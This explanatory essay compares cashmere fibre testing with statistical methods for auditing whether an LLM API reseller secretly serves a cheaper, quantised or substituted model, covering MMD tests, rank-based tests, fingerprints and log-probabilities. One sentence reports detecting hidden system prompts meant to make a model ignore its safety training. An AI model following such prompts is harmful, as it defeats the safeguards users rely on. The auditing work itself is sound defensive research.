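Leaving out S would hardly change this result, because both types vary by a similar proportion of their mean. The omission would matter if one type were much more uneven than the other. Badly dehaired cashmere, for example, contains a few coarse guard hairs, each of which can weigh as much as several fine fibres.

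The result also depends on chance, since the thousand fibres on the slides are a sample of the millions in the garment. If a proportion p of the garment's fibres are wool and the operator identifies n fibres chosen at random, the standard error of the measured proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95 times in 100 the measured proportion will fall within 1.9 points of the true 10 per cent. By weight, the wool content is 14.8 per cent, and the margin grows to about 2.6 points on either side.

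Measuring the diameters adds more uncertainty. If the laboratory measures only 100 fibres of each type, as the standard allows, the total margin is about 3 points. For a garment that is half cashmere and half wool by weight, it is about 4.3 points, so a single analysis could put a correctly labelled half-and-half blend outside the 3 per cent tolerance that the FTC generally applies. The laboratory has to identify and measure four times as many fibres to halve the margin.

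Two operators can also disagree by chance. If each identifies 500 fibres from the blend in the table and makes no mistakes, their results will still differ by more than 3 points in about a quarter of tests. A gap of that size does not show that either operator was wrong, so the standard's use of a third specimen is sensible.

### The operator's judgement

These margins assume that the operator identifies every fibre correctly. Suppose instead that the operator mistakes a proportion a of cashmere fibres for wool and a proportion b of wool fibres for cashmere. The share of wool in the operator's count will then on average be

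p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

For pure cashmere, p is zero and the formula gives a, so an operator who misreads two cashmere fibres in a hundred as wool will report about 2 per cent wool in a garment that has none. Unlike the error from chance, this error does not shrink if the operator looks at more fibres. It is a particular problem for garments labelled 100 per cent cashmere, for which the FTC allows no tolerance.

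Ainsworth and Zhang report that a new operator takes three to six months to learn to identify fibres, and that some never become good enough for commercial work. Trainees traditionally sat beside an experienced operator, which occupied both for long periods. SGS had three laboratories and up to 15 people measuring or training at once, so it began to build a computer course with images of fibre collected from known animals. The trainee identifies a fibre, learns whether the answer was right and, after a mistake, sees more examples of both types.

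Such images prepare a trainee better for the electron microscope than for the light microscope, because an electron microscope produces nearly the same picture in a real test as in the course. With a light microscope, the operator moves the focus up and down through the fibre and can follow it along the snippet, which gives more information but takes more skill to interpret. Cashmere from Iran differs from Mongolian cashmere, so an operator also needs experience with fibre from more than one region.

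SGS keeps testing its operators after they qualify. In each trial, everyone analyses the same material without consulting the others. The company expects a good operator to come within 4 per cent of the nominal composition each time, and within 2 per cent on average over the last four trials. The second limit is half the first, which is consistent with random errors, since averaging four results should halve them. Averaging doesn't reduce the error of an operator who consistently mistakes one sort of wool for cashmere, so that operator is more likely to fail the second limit. In one trial that Ainsworth and Zhang describe, a new trainee was far off, two other operators were borderline and the rest were acceptable.

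SGS compares the trial results with either the nominal composition or the operators' own average. Comparing with the average can reveal one operator who disagrees with colleagues, but not a mistake they all learned from the same training. Some clients also complain that results differ between laboratories. Ainsworth and Zhang attribute these differences partly to poor or inconsistent training and partly to the subjectivity of the work.

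SGS sells cashmere testing, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a job for specialists. But the 2023 ISO standard supports that view, stating that accuracy depends closely on the analyst's experience and familiarity with the fibres. Two laboratories can follow the same standard and differ considerably in how well they identify cashmere.

### Finishes and recycled fibre

Even an excellent operator needs to see a fibre's scales to identify it, and manufacturers often alter the scales. *Analytical Methods for the Identification and Quantitative Determination of Wool* gives the example of treatments that stop wool from felting in the wash, in which chlorine attacks the fibre's surface and a polymer then covers it. Ainsworth and Zhang write that heavy processing can sometimes make individual fibres in a finished garment impossible to identify. Mills also sell modified wool, which makes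 comparison with ordinary reference pictures less reliable.

ISO's *Qualitative and quantitative proteomic analysis of some animal hair fibres* (2020) states that identification by microscope is "becoming increasingly difficult" because manufacturers use more chemical and physical treatments. In *Highly Sensitive Qualitative and Quantitative Identification of Cashmere and Wool*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) call microscopy suitable only for undyed and undamaged fibre.

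Dye and damage make fibres harder to identify and the results less certain, but they do not always prevent identification. Li and colleagues examined four dyed commercial fabrics and found the fibres so damaged that they were hard to identify with an electron microscope. But a light-microscope analysis of the same fabrics gave cashmere percentages close to those from a chemical test of the proteins.

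Recycling can make fibres unrecognisable, because the machines that tear old garments apart break the fibres and fray their ends like a brush. Recycled cashmere is too weak to spin into yarn on its own, so mills mix it with other fibre. A laboratory may therefore receive a yarn in which only some of the cashmere is easy to identify. If the operator skips the doubtful fibres, the result will understate the share of whichever type is more damaged.

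### Letting software identify the fibres

Image recognition replaces the operator's judgement with a program trained on photographs of fibres from known animals. Some programs measure features that researchers chose, such as the pattern and texture of the scales, while others learn their own features from the images. Accuracy often exceeded 90 per cent in the studies that *Analytical Methods* reviewed, and reached 98 or 99 per cent in some recent ones.

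Most of these programs used images from light microscopes, which cannot reliably show the height of a scale. Their success suggests that the scale pattern alone is enough to separate wool from cashmere, at least when the fibre is in good condition. In nearly all the studies, the researchers photographed raw or combed fibre in good condition. Few tried finished garments, where a coating may hide the pattern that the program has learned.

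Most programs also had only two possible answers, wool and cashmere, so they had to assign a yak fibre to one or the other. A human operator can notice that it looks like neither. A program that identifies single fibres with 98 per cent accuracy, and is equally accurate on wool and cashmere, will misidentify about 20 of every 1,000 fibres from a pure cashmere sweater as wool. A laboratory could correct for a known error rate, but a rate measured on raw fibre may not hold for a dyed sweater.

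### Near-infrared light

A near-infrared instrument shines light just beyond the visible range onto the cloth and records how much the cloth reflects at each wavelength. The chemical bonds in the fibre absorb some wavelengths more than others, and the fibre's thickness and surface affect how it scatters the light. A computer compares the readings with those from samples of known fibres. The test is quick and leaves the garment intact, and some instruments are portable.

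The accuracy depends heavily on those known samples and on the calculation method. For the percentage of cashmere in a blend, the studies in *Analytical Methods* report standard errors from 0.5 to 13.1. In a test on goods from the market, a portable analyser was 93.3 per cent accurate for cashmere textiles and 96.6 per cent accurate for blends of cashmere and wool. The analyser is useful for deciding which garments to examine more closely, but an error rate of nearly 7 per cent is too high to justify accusing a seller.

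Colour can interfere with this method too. Natural pigment changes part of the near-infrared spectrum, so an instrument calibrated on white fibre may misidentify brown fibre. Dyes and finishes could have similar effects unless the known samples include them. To cover these treatments, the laboratory would need a large collection of authentic garments, which takes time to build.

### DNA

A DNA test identifies the animal from traces of DNA in the hair shaft rather than from the fibre's surface. The laboratory extracts the DNA, copies selected sequences many times with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and checks which species they match. This works especially well for telling yak from cashmere, because the fibres look alike but the animals are genetically distant. *Nachweis der Verfälschung von Produkten aus Kaschmirwolle* (2006), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IME, reports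 a test that found only sheep DNA in a pullover labelled as pure cashmere.

The DNA test can show that sheep's wool is present, but not reliably how much. Hair contains little DNA, and it is probably unevenly distributed, so the amount a laboratory recovers from each species is not proportional to the weight of the fibre. BSI's *Identification of some animal fibres by DNA analysis method*, the British edition of the international standard, accordingly describes the method as qualitative. The smallest share of foreign fibre that researchers could detect ranged from 1 to 10 per cent. A positive result might therefore come from a garment that is one-third wool or from one with a little stray wool from the mill.

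Dyeing damages DNA more than other processes do. If the sheep's DNA in a dark sweater has broken down while some of the goat's survives, the test could miss the wool. Finding sheep DNA is therefore stronger evidence than not finding it. The method also has trouble separating fibres from the same species, such as cashmere and mohair, which both come from goats.

### Protein

Protein is a more promising target because fibres are mostly protein, although the proteins of different animals are very similar. Li and colleagues identified 174 proteins in cashmere, 157 in wool and 156 in yak, and found 90 of them in all three. They found no single protein that reliably identified one species.

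They had more success with peptides, the fragments left when an enzyme cuts proteins at particular points. Of 65 candidate peptides, ten appeared in every sample from one species and in none from the other two. Two were from cashmere, four from wool and four from yak. A mass spectrometer can identify such peptides by their mass and by the pieces they break into. It also measures the strength of their signal, and the team used mixtures of known composition to convert the cashmere signal into a percentage.

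The experiment included a Chinese wool called "sheep cashmere". Its proteins grouped with those of Australian merino, well apart from those of goats, so a test of this kind would reject it as cashmere no matter how fine the wool was.

On known mixtures, the two cashmere peptides gave these results:

| True cashmere share | First peptide | Second peptide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 66% |
| 33% | 29% | 32% |
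| 20% | 19% | 18% |

The largest error is 6 percentage points, more than the 4 per cent that SGS allows a good operator. But the protein test depends less on a person's eye, so it should be easier to standardise across laboratories. Other studies in *Analytical Methods* report errors between about 3 and 7 per cent in either direction and a detection limit of around 5 per cent, so a small addition of wool could go undetected.

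On the four dyed fabrics, the protein results differed from those of the light microscope by no more than 15 per cent of the cashmere share. This is encouraging, but nobody knew the fabrics' true composition, so both methods could have made the same error. Only two or three of the four wool peptides appeared in each fabric, probably because chemical processing had made the proteins harder to extract or cut. Treatment therefore affects this method too, though using several markers for each species gives some protection.

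ISO's 2020 protein standard is meant to simplify extraction. The laboratory grinds the fibre to a fine powder, leaves it with the enzyme for 20 to 24 hours at 37 °C and measures the peptides released without a further chemical step. The standard describes the method as useful even for highly processed samples. But fibre thickness can't be measured from powder, so goat hair too coarse for the American definition of cashmere would still register as goat. The laboratory also has to identify the types of fibre by microscope before it begins. If it finds cashmere mixed with mohair, the protein method does not apply, and the standard refers the laboratory to microscopy for the percentages.

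## How a served model is compared with the declared one

A fibre laboratory can keep half of each specimen and examine it again, but an API customer can't examine the model itself, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and only text comes back. The customer can instead send many prompts and compare the answers with those of an authentic copy of the declared model.

A model's answers depend on its weights in ways an auditor can measure. Models differ in the words they use most, the facts they get wrong and how much their answers vary when someone repeats a prompt. One answer is rarely enough to identify a model, so the useful tests collect many and calculate how probable they would be if the provider were serving the declared model. The tests differ mainly in what the auditor needs. Some require the weights or a set of answers known to come from the declared model, while others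 require only access to the developer's official API. The most sensitive tests require numbers that the provider chooses to return with the text.

### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the reply is weak evidence. A provider can add a system prompt that tells a cheap model to give the expensive one's name. An honestly served model may also give a wrong name, because it can get its name only from its training or its system prompt, and training text from the web includes output from other models. Even a correct name is too imprecise, because a 4-bit copy has learned the same name as the original. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that questions about identity fail to reveal a change of size, version or precision.

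Exam scores are not much better for detecting a substituted model. An 8-bit copy usually scores almost as well as the original, so chance variation can hide the difference. Even on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a score near 78 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Exam scores also ignore everything in an answer except whether it is right.

### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) framed the problem as a *two-sample test*, and most later work has adopted or disputed that framing. The auditor collects one set of answers from the declared model and another from the API, using the same prompts and settings, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The auditor needs only authentic answers from the declared model, but for an open-weight model, auditors usually get them by running the weights.

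Counting how often each answer occurs does not work for long texts. Llama 3 chooses from 128,256 tokens at every step, so two answers of 250 tokens are almost never identical, even if the same model wrote both. The test therefore measures partial similarity with a *kernel*, a function k(y, y′) that returns a higher number the more alike two answers are.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the similarity of answers within each set with their similarity across the two sets:

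MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the declared model's distribution P, z and z′ are independent answers from the service's distribution Q, and E is the average over many draws. All four answers are to the same prompt, and a test with several prompts averages the result over the prompts. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

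Suppose every answer is one word, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The declared model says "yes" 75 per cent of the time and "no" 25 per cent, while the served model says each half the time. Two answers from the declared model match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the served model, and also for one answer from each model. The MMD is therefore 0.625 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125.

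For longer answers, Gao and colleagues chose a kernel based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It is quick to compute and needs few answers, but it can miss differences between models. If one model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, and another answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, then both say "yes" half the time in each position. The MMD is therefore zero, although the two models never give the same answer.

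Because samples vary, even two sets of answers from one model will usually give an MMD estimate slightly above or below zero. Gao and colleagues set the threshold by drawing both sets from the reference 1,000 times and calculating the MMD each time. An API fails at the 5 per cent level if its MMD is higher than 95 per cent of those values. An auditor with few authentic answers can instead use a permutation test, which repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits the answers at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. If the provider is honest, the original value should be typical of the recalculated ones.

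The auditor fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. The quality of a test then depends on its *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked copies. Watermarking slightly biases the choice of words so that a provider can recognise its own text later. The test was much weaker against a 16-bit copy of a 32-bit model, a change few customers would object to. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

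Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected almost every swap in every trial, and the exceptions were all within Meta's Llama family. It distinguished the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version only 75 per cent of the time. Models from the same family produced more similar text than models of the same size from different families. This is a problem for auditors because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a cheating host to use.

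The test can allow for some honest variation, such as in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues compared each commercial service they examined with a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference, and failed it only if it differed from both. The probability that a service matching either reference fails is therefore no higher than the limit chosen for the test.

### The rank-based uniformity test

The two-sample test treats the reference as a source of text. An auditor who has the weights can do more, because a local copy of the model can also calculate how probable it finds the API's answer. Zhu and colleagues built their test on this. It needs only one answer from the API for each prompt and proceeds as follows:

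1. The auditor sends each of n prompts to the API once.
2. The auditor runs the local copy on each prompt m times, with the same settings. In the experiments m was 100.
3. The local copy scores all the answers. At each position it lists every possible token from most to least likely, so that its first choice has rank 1, its second choice rank 2 and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens. Text made up entirely of first choices scores zero, and more surprising text scores higher.
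4. The auditor finds where the API's score falls among the m local scores.
5. A statistical test checks whether these positions, taken over all the prompts, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The position for prompt i is

rᵢ = (Lᵢ + UᵢTᵢ) / m,

where Lᵢ is the number of local answers with a lower score than the API's, Tᵢ is the number with an equal score, and Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the declared model, its answer is just one more draw from the distribution that produced the local ones. It is therefore as likely to land near the bottom as in the middle or at the top, and the values of r should be uniform.

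To measure the departure from uniformity, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. The auditor sorts the positions from lowest to highest, writes the i-th as r₍ᵢ₎, and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

With ten prompts, the evenly spaced values (2i − 1)/(2n) are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The table gives invented results for two providers.

| Evenly spaced value | Honest provider | Provider serving another model |
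|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The statistic is 0.058 for the honest provider and 0.685 for the other. An honest provider's statistic would exceed about 0.46 only 5 per cent of the time, so the first provider passes and the second fails. The second provider's positions are high because its model often picks tokens that are unlikely under the declared model. A provider that secretly lowered the temperature would also fail, because its positions would be crowded near zero.

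Zhu and colleagues compared the test with the MMD test on real conversations, allowing each 100 API answers per trial. They simulated providers that sent between none and all of the requests to a substitute, and averaged the power over that whole range. A test that accused 5 per cent of providers at random would score 0.05 on this measure. A score well below 1 may still belong to a test that reliably catches complete replacement, since the average includes small shares that are hard to detect. For quantised copies the scores were:

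| Served copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was usually better on 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test worked well on 8-bit copies, and for Gemma and Mistral the rank-based test did no better than making accusations at random.

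Larger changes were easier to catch. The test scored 0.858 to 0.895 at detecting hidden system prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. Zhu and colleagues also tested complete replacement by pairing five models with one another, and the rank-based test scored higher than the competing tests across the pairs.

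The choice of prompts also affected the result. For the 4-bit copy of Gemma, the rank-based test scored 0.392 on ordinary conversation, 0.297 on mathematics and 0.136 on programming, where the MMD test did slightly better. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test will be equally powerful on different kinds of prompts.

False alarms were rare when only the hardware differed. With the same weights on another type of graphics processor, the rank-based test rejected the served model 6 to 9 per cent of the time, against an intended 5, and the MMD test 8 to 14 per cent. A trivial formatting difference affected the MMD test far more. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, and the MMD test rejected it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent.

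For the rank-based test, the local copy must produce 10,000 answers for every 100 that the auditor buys from the API, which requires suitable hardware. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the test cannot check a reseller of a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

### Behavioural fingerprints

An auditor without the weights can send prompts to the developer's official API and record the model's responses. This record is called a *behavioural fingerprint* when the prompts are ones that different models tend to answer differently. The auditor later sends the same prompts to a reseller and compares the responses with the record. Some methods use fixed sets of questions, including LLMmap, which trains a classifier on the responses. Another method, ZeroPrint, measures how much a model's answers change after small alterations to the prompt.

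Zhang and colleagues ask models to produce something at random. A model's random choices are not evenly spread, and the pattern differs from one model to the next. In one experiment with 80 answers, the method flagged 78 per cent of switches to a different model, but only 8 per cent of cases in which the provider kept the same model and slightly changed the temperature. It did detect a temperature of zero, because the model then stops choosing at random.

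Some models act as agents, choosing among software tools such as a web search or a calculator. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in standard situations, records how often it picks each tool, and compares the frequencies with the MMD. It uses the simple kernel from the yes-or-no example, which is practical because a model has only a few tools to choose from. With enough samples, this kernel detects any difference in the frequencies. Developers now train models to use tools, so these preferences lie in the weights and depend less on the surrounding instructions. *AgentProv* reports that its test detected all 630 substitutions tried. When a provider added a system prompt to the genuine model, the test raised a false alarm 7 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the test of Gao and colleagues and 53 per cent for the rank-based test.

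A collection of fingerprints can also suggest which model a dishonest reseller is using. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) collected fingerprints from 16 models in ten families and tested both whether a service matched its claim and which of the 16 it most resembled. If the reseller's model is not in the collection, the closest match will be the wrong model, just as a program that knows only wool and cashmere will misidentify yak.

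### Knowledge-boundary probes

*KBF* makes its fingerprints from facts that a model only just knows. Most models know common facts, so those facts don't distinguish one model from another. When a fact is very obscure, a model guesses and may give a different answer each time. Questions between these extremes can get the same answer from one model every time, while other models often answer differently. The repeated answer may be wrong, and a consistent mistake can be a good marker because other models are less likely to share it.

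*KBF* tested how often four models repeated their recorded answers to boundary questions. On fresh attempts, each model gave its own recorded answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time. For common facts, the other models matched 78 to 96 per cent of the answers. For the most obscure facts, even the original model repeated its own answers less than half the time.

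To prepare a test, the auditor asks the official API to list items on some subject, each with a numerical value, and turns them into short questions. The auditor then repeats the questions under varied instructions and settings, and keeps those that always get the same answer. The auditor can also try the questions on a cheap model, since a question it answers the same way is less useful.

Next, the auditor measures how often the declared model contradicts its own recorded answers. Because this rate comes from a limited number of questions, *KBF* uses the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence bound, p₀, as the highest error rate to expect from an honest service. The auditor finally puts the questions to the reseller. If k of its n usable answers differ from the record, the test calculates

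Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀),

which is the probability of at least k mismatches if the true rate were p₀. The service fails if this is below 5 per cent.

For Claude Opus 4.6, *KBF* had 681 questions, and the model contradicted itself on 4.3 per cent of them. This gives a p₀ of about 6.4 per cent. A reseller that answered every question would fail at about 55 mismatches, or 8 per cent. The gap between 4.3 and 8 per cent protects an honest reseller from bad luck in either round of questioning. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different questions are independent, but mistakes about related facts may not be.

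*KBF* tested the method on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. It excluded substitutions in which the reseller would supply a model from a more expensive class than the one it sold, since the reseller would not profit from them. The method detected all 155 remaining substitutions, including 12 between members of the same family, and rejected none of the 16 controls, in which the endpoint served the declared model.

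The 155 detections are strong evidence that the method catches complete replacement. The 16 controls are weaker evidence about false alarms, because a test that wrongly flagged one honest provider in six would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 16. A later run with newer models added 28 controls and produced no false alarms.

The method also worked when the service added other text to the model's prompt. *KBF* compared five methods on five models, each in six configurations with different temperatures, added instructions (such as a customer-support role) and sometimes retrieved documents. It tested every method on 30 cases where the service ran the declared model and 60 where it substituted another.

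| Method | False alarms out of 30 | Substitutions caught out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| *KBF* | 0 | 60 |
| Two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | 29 | 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| Random-choice fingerprint of Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 48 |

The developers of the winning method ran this comparison, which suits their aims better than those of the two-sample test. Gao and colleagues designed the two-sample test to detect any change in the distribution of answers, including one caused by an added instruction, and it assumes that both sides use the same settings. Its 29 alarms were false only if the standard is whether the model is the same, regardless of the surrounding text. That is probably the right standard for a customer checking a reseller that adds its own instructions.

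*KBF* lists quantisation among the variations that leave its results mostly stable, so a seller could pass while serving undisclosed 4-bit copies. In cashmere testing, this would be like identifying a fibre's species but ignoring its diameter.

At the prices *KBF* recorded, one audit cost 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing 3,696 questions for six models cost about another seven dollars, and an auditor can reuse them until the developer releases a new version.

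### Log-probabilities

On request, some APIs return the *log-probability* of each token along with the text. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token. The APIs often also return the log-probabilities of a few likely alternatives.

Log-probabilities help because they give a token's probability directly, which an auditor would otherwise have to estimate from many randomly sampled answers. Suppose the declared model gives a certain first token a probability of 75 per cent and the served model gives it 70 per cent. An auditor who sees only text needs about 600 answers for an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, even if the declared model's probability is known exactly. An auditor who sees exact log-probabilities needs only one request to each model, which returns −0.288 for the declared model and −0.357 for the served one.

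The same model can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt, partly because computers round. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors keep more digits but also round, and the order in which they add can depend on how many other requests they are handling.

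*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) deals with this noise by averaging. Its test repeatedly requests a single token of output and compares the average log-probability of each candidate token with the average from an earlier date. The test is sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning and cheap enough to run continuously. Its main limitation is access, since only 23 per cent of the endpoints that answered on the router OpenRouter returned log-probabilities when asked.

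### Cai and colleagues' verdict on software tests

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Cai and colleagues found that tests on text alone had serious limits and that log-probabilities offered stronger guarantees. They saw the main difficulty as many providers not supplying log-probabilities. In the September 2025 revision, they called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and found that noise from ordinary serving defeats tests on log-probabilities even when providers supply them.

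In their experiments, a classifier trained to recognise a model's writing style failed to tell a quantised copy from the original, which supports the criticism of tests on text. The revision concludes that statistical tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

The later work on log-probabilities and the revision mostly concern different comparisons, so they conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that random noise moves a log-probability by about 0.02 from one request to the next. The average of 100 requests then has an error of about 0.002, so a shift of 0.01 is detectable. But if an honest host's software shifts the log-probability by 0.01 every time, averaging makes that shift detectable too, and the host appears to have changed the model. More data cannot remove a consistent offset, just as examining more fibres cannot correct an operator's consistent mistakes.

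*Log Probability Tracking* largely avoids the offset by comparing a service with its own past. It can show that something has changed since last month, which may be the model or only the software, but not that the service offered the declared model to begin with. To show that, the auditor has to compare two different installations, and Cai and colleagues' pessimism still applies there. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a service's calculations drift from those of the full-precision model, so it can allow for the noise an honest service produces, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

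Their verdict on text is too sweeping when one model has been completely replaced by another. In 2024, the two-sample test caught nearly every swap between different models, and *KBF* has since done the same with closed models and added instructions. It raised no false alarms among its controls and cost less than a dollar per audit. Tests on text can also tolerate legitimate differences in how hosts run a model, which *API-TAIL* requires of a valid audit.

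The verdict is better supported for quantised copies. The rank-based test catches many 4-bit copies but hardly any 8-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues did better in a few cases, using eight answers at a time. Their score is the probability that the test correctly ranks a pair of samples, one from each service, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 1.00 at telling a 16-bit service of Qwen3-235B from an 8-bit one, but only 0.67 at telling a 4-bit service of DeepSeek-V3.2 from an 8-bit one. But the two services in each pair came from different companies, which may also have run different software, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone how much of the difference was due to precision.

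## Detecting a small share of the cheaper product

A test that catches a complete replacement may miss a seller who replaces one part in twenty. Most of a diluted product is genuine, so the evidence against the seller is weaker and the tester's error can account for more of it. The added difficulty depends on whether the tester can identify the pieces one at a time, which a fibre operator usually can do but an API auditor often can't.

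### Four to seven per cent of other fibre

In fiscal year 2002, Japanese officials bought 12 coats, scarves and sweaters labelled 100 per cent cashmere. According to NITE's *FY2002 Market Monitoring Test Results*, six of them broke the labelling rules. Three, a man's coat, a woman's coat and a woman's scarf, contained 4 to 7 per cent other fibre, more than the 3 per cent Japan's rules allowed. The other faults were formal, such as wrong washing symbols.

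The three garments exceeded the allowance by 1 to 4 percentage points. Ainsworth and Zhang allow a good operator an error of 4 points, so a good operator could measure a true 3 per cent as 7 per cent.

This comparison overstates the doubt, because chance matters less when a garment is nearly pure. With the fibre diameters used earlier, a garment with 3 per cent wool by weight has about 19 wool fibres in every 1,000. An operator who identifies 1,000 fibres correctly will report between about 1.7 and 4.3 per cent wool in 95 tests out of 100. Chance could therefore explain a reading of 4 per cent but not one of 7. To report 7 per cent, the operator would also have to misread about four in every hundred cashmere fibres as wool. NITE and the economy ministry responded sensibly to such narrow margins. NITE heard the sellers' explanations before it reported to the ministry, which gave the sellers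 administrative guidance.

Finding no wool also leaves some doubt. In the electron-microscope method that Wortmann and colleagues describe, the first step covers only 150 fibres. If a proportion p of the garment's fibres are wool, the chance of finding none among the 150 is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 2 per cent (about 3 per cent by weight). A garment could therefore contain as much wool as Japan allows and still have a 5 per cent chance of showing none at this step.

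All of these calculations rely on the mill having mixed the fibres, so that one small specimen shows roughly the garment's proportions.

### Fifty-nine queries

An API mixes whole replies instead. Suppose the provider diverts each request to a cheaper model with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that n queries bring back at least one substituted reply is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each request has an independent probability ε of going to the cheaper model, the probability that at least one of n queries goes there is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This reaches 95 per cent when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε). It takes 29 queries if the share is 10 per cent, 59 if it is 5 per cent, and 299 if it is 1 per cent. When ε is small, the number is close to 3/ε.

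The arithmetic is the same as for the 150 fibres, but a substituted reply may be harder to recognise than a wool fibre under a microscope because it may look like any other reply. If the auditor recognises only half of the substituted replies, the share they can detect falls to 2.5 per cent and the number of queries needed rises to 119.

The auditor must also avoid mistaking genuine replies for substituted ones. An auditor who misjudges one genuine reply in a hundred has a 45 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of an honest provider's 59 replies. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the auditor can misjudge no more than about one genuine reply in 1,150.

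### Four hundred times as many

An auditor who can't recognise single replies can still compare whole batches, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let A be the average similarity of two answers from the declared model, B that of two answers from the substitute, and C that of one answer from each. Two answers from the diluted service then have an average similarity of

(1 − ε)²A + 2ε(1 − ε)C + ε²B,

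while one answer from the service and one from the declared model have an average similarity of (1 − ε)A + εC. When these go into the formula for the MMD, most of the terms cancel and leave

MMD(P, Q) = ε²(A + B − 2C) = ε² MMD(P, R).

The discrepancy is proportional to the square of the share of requests diverted. In the earlier example of a model that answers only "yes" or "no", replacing the model completely gave an MMD of 0.125. Diverting 5 per cent of requests to the same substitute gives about 0.0003, which is 400 times smaller.

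For an honest provider, the chance variation in the estimated MMD is roughly proportional to 1/n. An auditor therefore needs about 400 times as many answers to detect the smaller discrepancy equally well. If 100 answers are enough to detect complete replacement, detecting a 5 per cent share takes about 40,000.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε if the substitute often gives replies that the declared model almost never gives, and as 1/ε² if the two models' replies overlap too much. They note that statisticians had already described this boundary in work on rare contamination in data. For small shares, then, an auditor gains far more from recognising individual odd replies than from comparing averages more carefully.

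Cai and colleagues found that a batch test can fail to detect a small share of substituted answers. They mixed answers from two full-precision Llama models, each with 70 billion weights, with answers from 8-bit copies. They ran the MMD test 100 times at each of several proportions, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test rejected the service about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would reject an honest one.

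The square law helps to explain this result, since a copy that supplies a fifth of the answers produces only a twenty-fifth of the discrepancy it would produce by supplying them all. But an 8-bit copy is also one of the hardest substitutes to detect. With smaller models, the test rarely detected the copy even when it supplied every answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a provider can hide a quantised copy by mixing, but it provides little evidence about whether a provider could hide an unrelated model the same way.

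### Odd replies from closed models

Some questions make a substituted reply easier to recognise. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 25 such questions for each of two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The official model usually answered them correctly, while at least two of three cheaper models usually failed. The researchers then simulated diluted services by drawing from real answers, with five attempts at each question.

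When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10 per cent of the answers, the test flagged 94 per cent of the simulated services claiming to sell Opus and 47 per cent of those claiming to sell Astra. One likely reason is that the official Opus answers used for comparison were wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, against 3.2 per cent for Astra, so a wrong answer was stronger evidence of a substitute in the Opus test.

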